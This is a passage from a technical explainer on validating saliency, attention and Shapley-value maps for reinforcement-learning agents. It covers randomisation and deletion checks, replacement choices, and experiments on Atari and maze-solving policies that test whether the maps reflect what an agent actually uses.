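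The same researchers' earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), introduced a version that shares out the agent's performance. Later methods share out different quantities. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the state value estimated by a critic network, which is a prediction in SVERL's terms. *BXRL* (2026) replaces the return with a measure of whatever behaviour the user wants explained. *ReShap* (2026) uses the policy's output, either its action or an action's probability. A caption with only the label "Shapley values" therefore omits the quantity being shared out, which is what a reader most needs to know.

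Averaging behaviour maps over an episode is also risky. Beechey and colleagues prove that, when hidden cells are filled in their way, each feature's share in the probability of a given action averages exactly zero over the states the agent visits. The shares measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, and these cancel. An average map for "up" would therefore be blank for every agent, including F and T. Averaging only over steps with food above the agent avoids the problem.

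### Twenty-five deletions or 33 million subsets

A single-deletion map of a 5×5 view takes 25 runs of the policy, plus one on the original view. Deleting every pair of cells takes another 300 runs and would expose both scenes above. Exact Shapley values need the output for every subset of cells, and 25 cells have 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 subsets.

Using empty floor as the replacement greatly reduces the number of runs needed, because every empty cell then has a share of 0 and leaving it out doesn't change the other cells' shares. For a view with six occupied cells, the 64 runs that find all the smallest masks are also enough to compute the shares.

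The saving disappears if the replacement can put something into an empty cell. Beechey and colleagues use a replacement that does this, and they also average each output over many states. They describe a 4×4 Minesweeper board, with 16 cells and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit of exact computation. For larger problems, one can estimate the shares by sampling. Restoring 25 cells one at a time in 1,000 random orders takes about 25,000 runs and gives an estimate for every cell.

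Training a network to predict the shares is another option. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the policy's output from any subset of features and a second to turn these estimates into Shapley values. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. They also ran the method on versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, which is enough for a 5×5 view with one feature per cell. The number of training updates hardly grew, but nobody can check the accuracy at those sizes. A low training loss for the second network shows that it fits the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. A variant without the first network halved the training time and was more accurate in the small game.

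### What to put in the cell

Deleting a cell's contents always means putting something else there, and the policy responds to the replacement as well as to the removal. Greydanus and colleagues used blur instead of the grey squares of earlier image work because a grey square adds its own edges and colours. Blur doesn't suit grids, because it would turn a level-2 item into food with fractional levels spread over several cells, which the game never produces.

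Empty floor is usually the best replacement for food and teammates, since agents often see views without them. The changed cell has to match empty floor in every layer. If one layer codes free cells as 1 and blocked cells as 0, setting all of a food cell's entries to 0 marks the cell as blocked, and the network may process it as a wall. When the observation is a list, an item's entry can be replaced with (−1, −1, 0), the code for an absent item, which already appears in training.

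Impossible views mislead because training doesn't constrain what a network does with them. Two networks can agree on every view the game can produce but disagree on food of level 0.1, which never appears in it. Perturbation maps that use such food would then differ, even though the two agents play identically. *ReShap* notes the same problem with partial inputs, for which a trained policy is generally undefined. Beechey and colleagues point out that a special "unknown" code helps only if the agent met it in training and had a reason to treat it as missing information.

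Replacing a cell's content with its average often creates this kind of impossible food. If a cell holds a level-2 item in one view out of 20, its average level is 0.1. It is better to copy real contents from other recorded views and average the policy's outputs. Copying from any recorded view is called the marginal approach, and copying only from views that match the cells still visible is called the conditional approach.

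This choice can determine whether F and T get different maps. Suppose that during play the agents meet only two kinds of view, equally often: food above with a teammate on the left, or neither. Under the conditional approach, seeing either object implies that the other is there too. T's expected value for moving left is therefore 0.5 when everything is hidden and 1 when either object is visible, so each object gets a share of 0.25. The same is true of F's value for moving up. The two agents get identical maps, although F ignores teammates and T ignores food. Under the marginal approach, F's map gives 0.5 to the food and 0 to the teammate, and T's map does the reverse.

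Beechey and colleagues know that conditional values can credit a feature the policy never uses, but they mostly prefer them anyway. They argue that the marginal approach can evaluate the policy on states that don't exist, which makes the results impossible to interpret, and that trained networks rarely ignore an input altogether. Conditional values measure which information predicts the agent's behaviour, which is reasonable to want to know. But the F and T example is a strong reason not to use them to support the claim that an agent uses the food.

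In a grid world, one can avoid much of this dispute, because a view can be legal even if the agent has never seen it. One can remove either the food or a teammate from the simulated board and redraw the view from the game, which leaves the other in place and keeps all the layers consistent. Puri and colleagues do something similar in chess, where they skip any deletion that would make the position illegal, such as removing a king. In the objects collection game, which always has 25 objects, a removed object should reappear somewhere outside the view. One can also move objects within the view to test a specific reading of a map.

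Deleting a cell's contents can't reveal that an agent relies on a cell being empty. Mott and colleagues and Puri and colleagues both note this limitation, and Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces as well as removing them. In the example view, 22 cells other than the agent's own are empty. Testing each one with a food item and then with a teammate takes 44 more runs. This would reveal, for instance, an agent that moves right only because no teammate stands to its right.

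### Gradients and relevance

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as one entry changes slightly. F's value for moving up rises by 0.5 per food level, so the gradient on the food entry is 0.5 and the gradient on the teammate entry is 0. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all entries. But a small change to a food level has no meaning in the game, and a gradient can miss an effect that has levelled off. If Q(up) is the sum of two food levels, capped at 1, and both items are level 1, a slight change to either level leaves Q(up) at 1, so both gradients are 0.

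Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, address the second problem. The method averages each entry's gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as the empty view, to the actual view, then multiplies the average by the entry's total change. For the capped sum, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each item gets 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. But the result again depends on views the game can't produce, because the line passes through food levels such as 0.3 and 0.7.

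Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs according to their contributions. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but that doesn't guarantee that it is divided correctly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses this as its main method, partly because it takes less computation than running the policy repeatedly, and adds up the relevance of all the pixels in an object.

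Gradient-based methods are attractive for large images, where deleting one pixel at a time takes thousands of runs. Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which still leaves 256 patches on an 80×80 frame. For a 5×5 view, a gradient-based method replaces 26 runs with one forward and one backward pass, a saving that is rarely worth the extra uncertainty.

### When to choose perturbation

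Perturbation is the natural first choice for a trained policy with a small view. It requires only the policy's outputs for chosen views, with no retraining or access to the weights. Puri and colleagues could apply it to Stockfish, a chess engine that gradients cannot pass through. If the action values are hidden, we can still record which deletions change the chosen move, but this misses effects too small to change the move.

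Changing cells is a weaker choice for large images, or when nobody can build legal altered views. A learned mask may then be more practical, particularly for long recordings. Published comparisons are of limited help in choosing a method. Saulières counted 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents and found that only 55 compared their explanations with another method's.

For a foraging agent, a sensible order is to delete the occupied cells one at a time, then test every subset of them if there are few enough, and then place food and teammates in empty cells. A report should show the signed change in every action value next to the coloured map and state exactly what replaced the original cell contents. If two objects have equal Shapley values, the outputs with each object alone will show whether the agent needed both or whether either one was enough.

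## Checking whether a map depends on the trained policy

Each kind of map discussed so far can be wrong about F or T under some architectures, penalties or replacements. Four checks catch most such errors: randomising the network's weights, deleting cells in order of brightness, testing the method on policies with a known rule, and repeating the whole procedure. Running them in this order makes sense because a map that doesn't depend on the weights needs no further testing.

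### Randomise the weights and remake the map

The first check is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and make the map again for the same view. The randomized network has not been trained to forage, so if its map looks like the original, the original shows the input rather than the policy.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the network's layers cumulatively from output to input, and in a second version one layer at a time. After each step they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation and measures of visual similarity. Plain gradient maps changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers they randomised. The output of an edge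 detector, which uses no network, closely resembled some of the maps.

Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients scores, so the signed rank correlation fell to about zero, but the outline of the photographed bird remained visible. Shapes stayed particularly visible for handwritten digits on a background of zeros, because integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give such a background a score of zero whatever the weights are.

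Most grid views, like those digits, are largely empty. Suppose six cells of a 5×5 view hold objects, and we make perturbation maps by replacing each cell with empty floor. Every network, trained or random, then scores 0 on the 19 empty cells and usually above 0 on the six objects. If two networks rank the objects in unrelated orders, the rank correlation over all 25 cells still averages 0.98, and even exactly opposite orders give 0.95. A correlation over the whole view would therefore wrongly suggest that the map doesn't depend on the weights. The comparison should use only the six occupied cells, where unrelated orders average 0 and opposite orders give −1.

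In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues dispute what the test can establish. They point out that pure noise passes easily, because two noise maps don't resemble each other, and they show why a good map may change only a little. If the early layers ignore some feature of the input, randomising the later layers can't make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should stay dark there. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than gradients under randomisation but clearly better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Randomising all the layers avoids the problem with the early ones and takes little time with the small networks that foraging agents use.

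Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the test's choice of images. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a random network may respond mostly to the digit, and a trained one should too, so we can learn nothing about the method from similar maps. Guided backpropagation passed the test when each picture contained several objects. A grid view that contains only one food item has the same problem as the single digit, so the test needs views with both food and teammates.

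The result of this check also depends on which layers produce the map. DA3-X computes its attention weights before the action head, so randomising only the head leaves the heatmap unchanged, even though the agent's moves become arbitrary. The NA²Q mask doesn't depend on the layer that computes the action values either. Testing a learned mask such as SSINet's requires training a new mask network for the randomised policy, because the old one was fitted to the original.

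### The randomisation test on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the test on deep Q-networks for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods:

- Occlusion covers a square patch with one colour and records the change in the chosen action's value.
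- Noise Sensitivity is the blur-based score from Greydanus and colleagues.
- SARFA is the score that Puri and colleagues developed for explaining a single action.
- RISE covers many random parts of the frame and averages the results.
- LIME blacks out different combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the outputs.

Most of the methods clearly depended on the trained weights. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed comparatively little when the output layer was randomized. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find out why. Replacing the blur with black made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions made the maps much more dependent on the output layer. This supports the criticism from Puri and colleagues that a score over all actions picks up changes irrelevant to the chosen action.

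LIME's maps stayed similar by one measure, which compares edges. This is probably because LIME divides a frame into the same regions for every network, so the borders between them stay in place. A researcher should therefore check what a similarity measure responds to before rejecting a method.

### Delete cells from brightest to dimmest

A map that passes the randomisation test depends on the weights, but it may still highlight the wrong cells. The next check deletes cells one at a time, brightest first, and records the value of the originally chosen action after each deletion. If the brightest cells are the ones that matter, this value falls early.

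The example view contains one food item and one teammate. In this view, agent F's value for moving up is 1 when the food is present and 0 when it is gone. The table leaves out the agent's own cell and averages over all ways of breaking ties.

| Order of deletion | Q(up) after 1 deletion | after 2 | after 12 | Average number of deletions until Q(up) is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food first (F's correct map) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
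| Non-empty cells first | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Random order | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| Teammate first (T's correct map) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 13 |

The check catches the worst mistake, giving F the map that belongs to T. But a map that brightens every non-empty cell needs only half a deletion more than the correct map, and it uses no information about the policy. A plot of the view's contents, with 2 on the food and 1 on the teammate, needs 1 deletion for F, the best possible score. For T it needs 2, compared with 12.5 for random order, even though T ignores the food, which the plot makes brightest. Beating random order in a grid is therefore very weak evidence that a map depends on the policy.

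Image researchers have found weaker versions of this problem. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a completely randomised network did slightly better than random maps on the deletion test. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues retrained the classifier after each round of deletions. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random order. The paper also included an edge filter, which does not use the network, as a second control.

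Retraining the image classifier was justified. When a random 90% of each image was replaced, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the strangeness of the altered images, not from missing information. Retraining a foraging agent, however, produces a different policy, and the question is about the original one. Replacing objects with empty floor avoids strange views without retraining.

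### Why the plain rule is hard to beat

Grid views contain few objects. In both of the foraging tasks on which Liu and colleagues trained NA²Q, agents and food items together number six on a 10×10 board, so each agent has five other objects spread over the remaining 99 cells. If these are placed at random, a 5×5 view that lies fully on the board contains 24 × 5/99 ≈ 1.2 of them on average. When a view contains a single object, the non-empty-cell rule gives the correct map for every policy that responds to that object. The map also looks sensible to people, who expect objects, rather than floor, to matter.

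Crowded views better separate a correct map from the plain rule. If F sees six objects and only one of them is the food it follows, the plain rule takes 3.5 deletions on average, while the correct map still takes 1. Researchers should select such views and report the map's lead over the plain rule as well as over random order.

A map can also do worse than the plain rule. In the scene where either of two food items is enough, a single-deletion map scores both at 0. With ties broken at random, following the map takes 16.7 deletions on average to remove both items, whereas the plain rule takes 2. Such a result is useful because it points to objects that can substitute for each other. If a policy uses every object in view, the plain rule is right, and no map can do much better.

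### What the Atari benchmark found

Huber and colleagues used insertion rather than deletion because deletion is too similar to how perturbation maps are made. A single-deletion map ranks first the cell whose deletion has the largest effect, so its deletion curve starts well by construction. Insertion begins with a fully covered frame and uncovers about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, starting with the brightest in the map. A large area under the curve means the chosen action recovers quickly.

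They measured the action's value itself and also its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. They covered the frames either with black or with random pixels. These are the mean areas for the advantage with Huber and colleagues' main settings for SARFA, the best of the five methods on this measure in three of the four games when the cover was black:

| Game | SARFA, black cover | Random order, black cover | SARFA, random pixels | Random order, random pixels |
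|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA beats random order in every game when the test covers parts of the image with black, and loses in every game when the test uses random pixels, though the scores vary widely between states. When Huber and colleagues made SARFA's maps with noise instead, its Ms. Pac-Man score with random pixels rose to 1.12, but its results with a black cover fell to about the level of random order. The test therefore partly measures whether the map was made with the same replacement that the test uses.

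The results with a black cover may also overstate the maps' quality. Most Atari backgrounds are close to black, so uncovering background on a black frame changes almost nothing. Uncovering all the non-black pixels first might also beat random order. The benchmark doesn't test that order, so we can't tell how much of SARFA's lead comes from the policy.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, even for a linear model, the choice of replacement for deleted pixels can determine which method scores best on a deletion test. With zeros as the replacement, integrated gradients, occlusion and two other methods score best. If the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, plain gradients and a smoothed version of them score best. A paper on a grid world should therefore state the replacement used in both the map and the test, and ideally repeat the test with objects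 copied from other recorded views.

Deletion can also be used to measure effects on the outcome of a task. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) removes the highest-ranked parts of a robot policy's input, reruns the whole task from the same starting state and records whether the robot succeeds. Its rankings did better on this test than rankings by immediate change in the action. For a foraging agent, the equivalent measure is the amount of food collected. Like SVERL's outcome maps, such a test concerns the agent's success rather than its choice of a single move.

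### Try the method on policies with a known rule

Deletion curves compare a map with the behaviour of a policy whose rule nobody knows. Agents F and T allow a more direct check because the correct map for every view is known in advance. A method has to be tested on both agents, since even a plot of the view's contents can match the correct map for F.

Perturbation methods can run directly on a hand-written rule. Attention and gradient methods need a network, so one has to be trained to imitate the rule. Food and teammates must appear independently of each other during that training. If a teammate always stands beside the food, the network can imitate the rule perfectly by using the teammate's position, and the "known" answer taken from the rule will be wrong for that network.

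Yona and Greenfeld ran a version of this test on images that contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, each to 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had to use.

Agent C is a harder test than F or T because its choice between two food items depends on whether a teammate is present. If a method handles F and T but leaves the teammate out of C's map, it can be trusted only for policies that respond to each object separately, and nobody knows beforehand whether a trained policy does that.

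Two recent benchmarks test explanations on users, using agents with known properties. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 participants explanations of single decisions and asked which goal the agent had. Participants chose correctly 22.5% of the time with SARFA maps, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and 53.0% of the time with the best method, which played videos of similar situations from the agent's training.

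The SARFA maps may still have been faithful. A ghost can matter both to an agent that hunts it and to one that flees from it, so a correct map may look the same for both. Participants' accuracy was only weakly related to their confidence, and unrelated to their ratings of how well they understood an explanation. Survey responses calling a map helpful are therefore poor evidence that people have understood the agent.

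Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to give a coding agent a deliberately broken policy and an explanation method, and to measure how well the repaired policy performs. One of the planned environments is a 6×6 grid with large treasures, small treasures and pits. In one version, a fault makes the policy care too little about distant rewards, so it settles for small treasures nearby. The score is

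(performance after repair − broken performance) / (intact performance − broken performance),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Each method's headline result is its lead over a coding agent that gets no explanation. This comparison matters because a capable programmer may find the fault from the code alone. So far Rachum and colleagues have published the design and no results. They predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

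### Repeat over seeds, episodes and small changes

A single convincing map may be due to chance, either in the method or in the policy's training. Some methods, such as learned masks and sampled Shapley values, involve randomness, and repeated runs on the same policy and view show how much the map varies because of the method. Policies trained from different random seeds may have learned different rules, in which case their maps should differ too. Each policy needs its own deletion curve, and averaging the maps could hide that half the policies behave like F and half like T.

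Views should come from many episodes, since consecutive steps of one episode are nearly the same. Huber and colleagues needed ten states to represent 1,000 when they tuned their methods. An algorithm that picks out important and varied moments worked best when they required the states to be very different, and did worse than random selection when that requirement was weak.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the same 50 inputs throughout training, so any change in the scores must come from the network's weights. Foraging researchers who save their networks during training can do the same with little extra work. If they also save the network before its first update, comparing it with the trained network provides a randomisation test.

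Small changes to the view can test whether the map stays the same when the decision stays the same. In a grid, the smallest meaningful change is to add, remove or move one object. For F, adding a second teammate leaves every action value unchanged, so the food should stay as bright as before. Attention weights can fail this test because the new teammate may take a share of the weight. Swapping the food and the teammate should move F's bright cell left with the food. If the bright cell stays where it was, it may reflect an artifact of the method or a bias in the network toward that position.

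### What four passes leave open

A map can pass every check and still omit a cause. For example, an SSINet-style mask for agent C might keep only the upper food item. A new mask trained for a randomised policy will usually be different. Deleting the upper item changes C's move at once, whereas the plain rule takes 1.33 deletions on average. The same method is right about F and T, and the mask may come out the same in every run. Yet C moves up only because a teammate is present, and the mask leaves the teammate's cell dark. The fourth check reveals this omission only if one of the small changes removes that teammate.

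A deletion curve uses only a map's ranking of the cells. A map with 0.90 on the food and 0.89 on the teammate has the same curve as one with 0.90 and 0.01, although a reader would draw different conclusions from the two. Testing the map's numbers requires comparing them separately with the measured changes in the action values.

Finally, the checks test which cells matter, but not which properties of those cells matter. F's food cell would pass whether F responded to the food's level, its position or merely the presence of something in that cell.

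## Moving from highlighted cells to a statement about food

A map that has passed its checks supports a statement about cells, such as "in this view, the policy's output depends on the cell two above the agent". "The agent attends to the food" is a broader claim, because it applies to every view that contains food and means that the policy responds to the food itself, rather than to a position where food often lies or an object often found beside it.

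Moving from highlighted cells to a statement about food takes five steps. A researcher writes down an interpretation of the cells, adds up the weight on each kind of object over many time steps, compares the totals with those expected from the objects' frequency and positions alone, uses the interpretation to predict behaviour, and changes the game to test the prediction.

### Write the reading down before looking

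Someone who looks through enough maps will find one that fits almost any story about the agent. A reading written before seeing the maps can't be adjusted to fit them, and writing it requires deciding what "attends to" means. Atrey, Clary and Jensen give a template for such readings in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*: certain objects are salient (bright on the map), so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For foraging, this could become "food is bright, so the agent has learned to recognise items it can load, and it steps towards the nearest one". Including the behaviour makes the reading testable, because the agent could step somewhere else.

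Atrey and colleagues quote a published reading that fails this standard. According to that reading, an agent playing the Atari game Seaquest notices a diver but misunderstands it as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could refute a "misunderstanding", or refute the statement "The agent is interested in food". A written reading should also state which kind of map it is based on, which views it applies to and what result would count against it.

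### Add up the weight and find the base rate

One picture is a poor basis for a general claim, and the NA²Q foraging figure, for instance, shows a single time step. To cover many steps, scale each map so that its weights sum to 1 and write w_tj for the weight of cell j at step t. Over T steps with food in view, the food's share is

A = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_{j with food} w_tj.

An even spread of weight, which would give one food item in a 5×5 view 4%, is the wrong baseline if both the food and the weight favour certain positions. Suppose the cell directly above the agent always gets half the weight, whatever it contains, and the other 24 cells share the rest equally. Suppose also that most food lies near the top of the board, so the food is directly above the agent in 60% of steps. The food's average share is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5/24 ≈ 0.31, nearly eight times the even share, although the map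 doesn't respond to food.

A better base rate uses the average weight w̄_j of each position and the fraction f_j of steps in which that position holds food:

B = Σ_j f_j w̄_j.

B is the share that the food would get, on average, if each map were paired with the view from a randomly chosen step. In the example, B is 0.31, the same as the actual share A, so the apparent preference for food disappears. It is less safe to conclude that the agent ignores food, because if food only ever appears in one position, A equals B for every possible map, including a correct map of an agent that follows food.

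Perturbation maps that replace cells with empty floor need another comparison, because all the weight falls on objects. In a view with one food item and three teammates, the food would get 25% of the weight if the map treated all objects alike. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so the sum should use absolute values. Walls fill many cells, so their total should appear next to the average per wall cell.

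### Food at 40%, the wall beside it at 35%

Suppose an attention map over a 25-cell view gives the food 40% of the weight, ten times its even share. In every recorded view, the food is next to a single wall cell, which gets 35%. Base rates can't show whether the agent is responding to the food or the wall, because both appear equally often and in neighbouring positions. The five-point difference doesn't mean much either, since a large attention weight can have a small effect.

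At least four rules fit these maps, and on the original board they all produce the same moves. The rules come apart once someone edits the board:

| Board | Responds to food | Responds to the wall | Needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and wall above | up | up | up | up |
| Food above, no wall | up | no preference | no preference | up |
| Wall above, no food | no preference | up | no preference | up |
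| Food on the left, wall above | left | up | no preference | left or up |

"The agent attends to the food" is right for an agent that follows the rule in the first column and wrong for one that responds to the wall. For the other two rules, it is incomplete.

A perturbation map with the same 40% and 35% would narrow the choice, because removing either the food or the wall evidently changes the output. But if the network was trained only on views with food beside a wall, some of that change may occur because the edited view is unfamiliar. Training didn't favor one rule over another, so different agents may have learned different rules, and the edits have to be repeated for each one. If food and wall appear without each other in a small fraction of the recorded steps, scoring those steps separately is an easy first test.

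### Moving, removing and relabelling food

Edits can also show which property of the food an agent responds to, which a single number on the food's cell cannot. Consider four rules for the value of moving up, in the familiar view with a level-2 item two cells above the agent:

| Q(up) is | Original view | Food level cut to 1 | Food replaced by a level-2 teammate | Food moved to the agent's right | Food removed |
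|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half the level of the food above (agent F) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if any food is above | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if anything at all is above | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if food is anywhere in view | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the food has the same effect in all four rows, so the four agents have identical deletion maps. Lowering the food's level identifies the agent that uses it. Replacing the food with a teammate identifies the agent that responds to any object, and moving the food identifies the one that goes up whenever food is visible, wherever it is. If the view includes the agent's own level, changing that too would show whether the agent responds to the food's level itself or to whether it can load the food alone.

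A fuller test of position is to place the food in turn in each of the 23 cells that neither the agent nor its teammate occupies, run the policy once for each, and draw an arrow for the agent's preferred move. If the agent goes to food, each arrow will point towards the food's cell. A heatmap can't show the direction of a move because it shows only how bright each cell is.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, relabelled objects in this way to make five maps, each for a different property. Their agent played a simple strategy game that it received as seven 40×40 layers of numbers, much like a grid-world view. They removed a tank by setting its entries to zero, turned a friend into an enemy by moving its entries from one layer to another, and did the same for an object's size and for whether it was a city or a fort. They changed health,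 a continuous number, by 30%.

Anderson and colleagues divided each map by the largest value it reached in 16,855 recorded episodes, so equal brightness in the maps of two properties doesn't mean equal effect. A fully bright health map could reflect a much smaller change in the agent's values than a fully bright friend-or-enemy map. Using the raw changes in action values would avoid this problem for foraging agents.

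An edit can also change more than its designer intended. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention, all of which have equivalents in foraging. A distortion changes the input without changing the state of the game, such as writing a food level of 0.1 into the view. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game but keeps the relation of interest, such as mirroring the whole scene, which leaves the food just as easy to load. A "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes the relation of interest. For example, moving a level-2 item next to a teammate changes its position but also how soon two agents could load it together.

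### Readings of Atari maps that failed

To find out how researchers used such maps, Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds (gradient, perturbation, object-deletion and attention maps). Eleven of the papers used maps to support a total of 46 claims about an agent. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims had further experimental evidence, and none of the nine based on attention maps did. The survey dates from 2019, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

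One test it lists is a good model for testing claims about foraging. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right next to a path it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it, though someone who had only watched the agent collect pellets would have said that it looks for food.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three readings themselves. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. They edited scenes from the games and made gradient, perturbation and object-deletion maps of them.

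In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Maps are often bright where the ball has opened a tunnel through the bricks, and are popularly read as showing that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that is right, the bright region should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the pattern. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so this reading confuses object and place in the same way as the food example.

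Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a board of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the heatmap as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the score's brightness followed almost the same course as before. For object-deletion maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The agent did depend on the score, so it was correct to highlight it, but the brightness gave almost no indication of how the agent used the score or how much a given change would reduce its rewards.

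The third reading, which Atrey and colleagues formed by watching episodes, was that enemies become brighter as they approach the player because the agent has learned to watch for nearby threats. Across 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and brightness in the object-deletion maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies, with differing signs. In the perturbation maps, all five enemies were slightly brighter when nearer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, which could have been taken as support. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The original pattern was probably due to something else that tends to accompany closeness during play.

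The Breakout and enemy experiments, however, measured only whether the map changed as the reading predicted. They didn't test whether the agent sent the ball towards the shifted tunnel or fled from the enemy that had been moved closer. The results refute these explanations of the brightness, but the agent may still aim at tunnels and avoid nearby enemies. A foraging experiment should record the action values as well as the new map after each edit.

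### A network that learned both the cheese and the corner

The best-studied case of food confounded with place comes from a maze game. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 squares at the top right of the maze, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned nearly the same reward. The network receives an image of the whole maze, unlike a foraging agent with a local view.

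Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when this distance was shorter, even after accounting for the number of steps it would have to walk. A correct statement about this agent therefore has to include the conditions under which it goes to the cheese and those under which it goes to the corner.

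They then looked for the cheese's location inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers called activations. They picked out by eye 11 channels that were bright at the cheese's location. At this point, the evidence was like that from a heatmap, because it showed only that the network stored the location.

Mini and colleagues next tested whether the network uses these 11 channels to choose its actions. They ran it on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The difference between the two figures matters more than the 40%, because any replacement might disturb the network. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some information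 about other features of the maze.

Manually setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This is stronger evidence that the activation represents the cheese's location than a deletion score would be, because a deletion score measures only whether the output changes, not whether it changes in the way that interpretation predicts.

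Editing the channels only partly controlled where the agent went. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how readily the agent would walk straight to each square, using the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path. The average over small mazes was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found. Subtracting the difference between the agent's activations with and without cheese weakened its pursuit of the cheese, but adding the same difference didn't strengthen it.

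A similar experiment on a foraging network would fill the channels that track food with activations from a view with food on the left, then check whether the agent moves left. To test a claim about behaviour alone, moving the food is simpler and also captures any routes through the network that the chosen channels miss. Editing the activations is worthwhile for a claim that a particular part of the network represents food.

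### From single pictures to measured shares

Instead of using single maps, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures the share of weight on each labelled object and tracks these shares through training. Beylier, Selder and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with four learning algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents first shifted weight from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their rewards noticeably improved. Later, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN put about 60% of the weight on the bricks, while those trained with A2C and PPO put about 20% there.

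Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks to see whether the difference mattered. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and a wall, which had both received little weight, affected none of the agents. The profiles therefore predicted which agents would fail. The test changed only colour, so the A2C and PPO agents may still use the bricks' positions.

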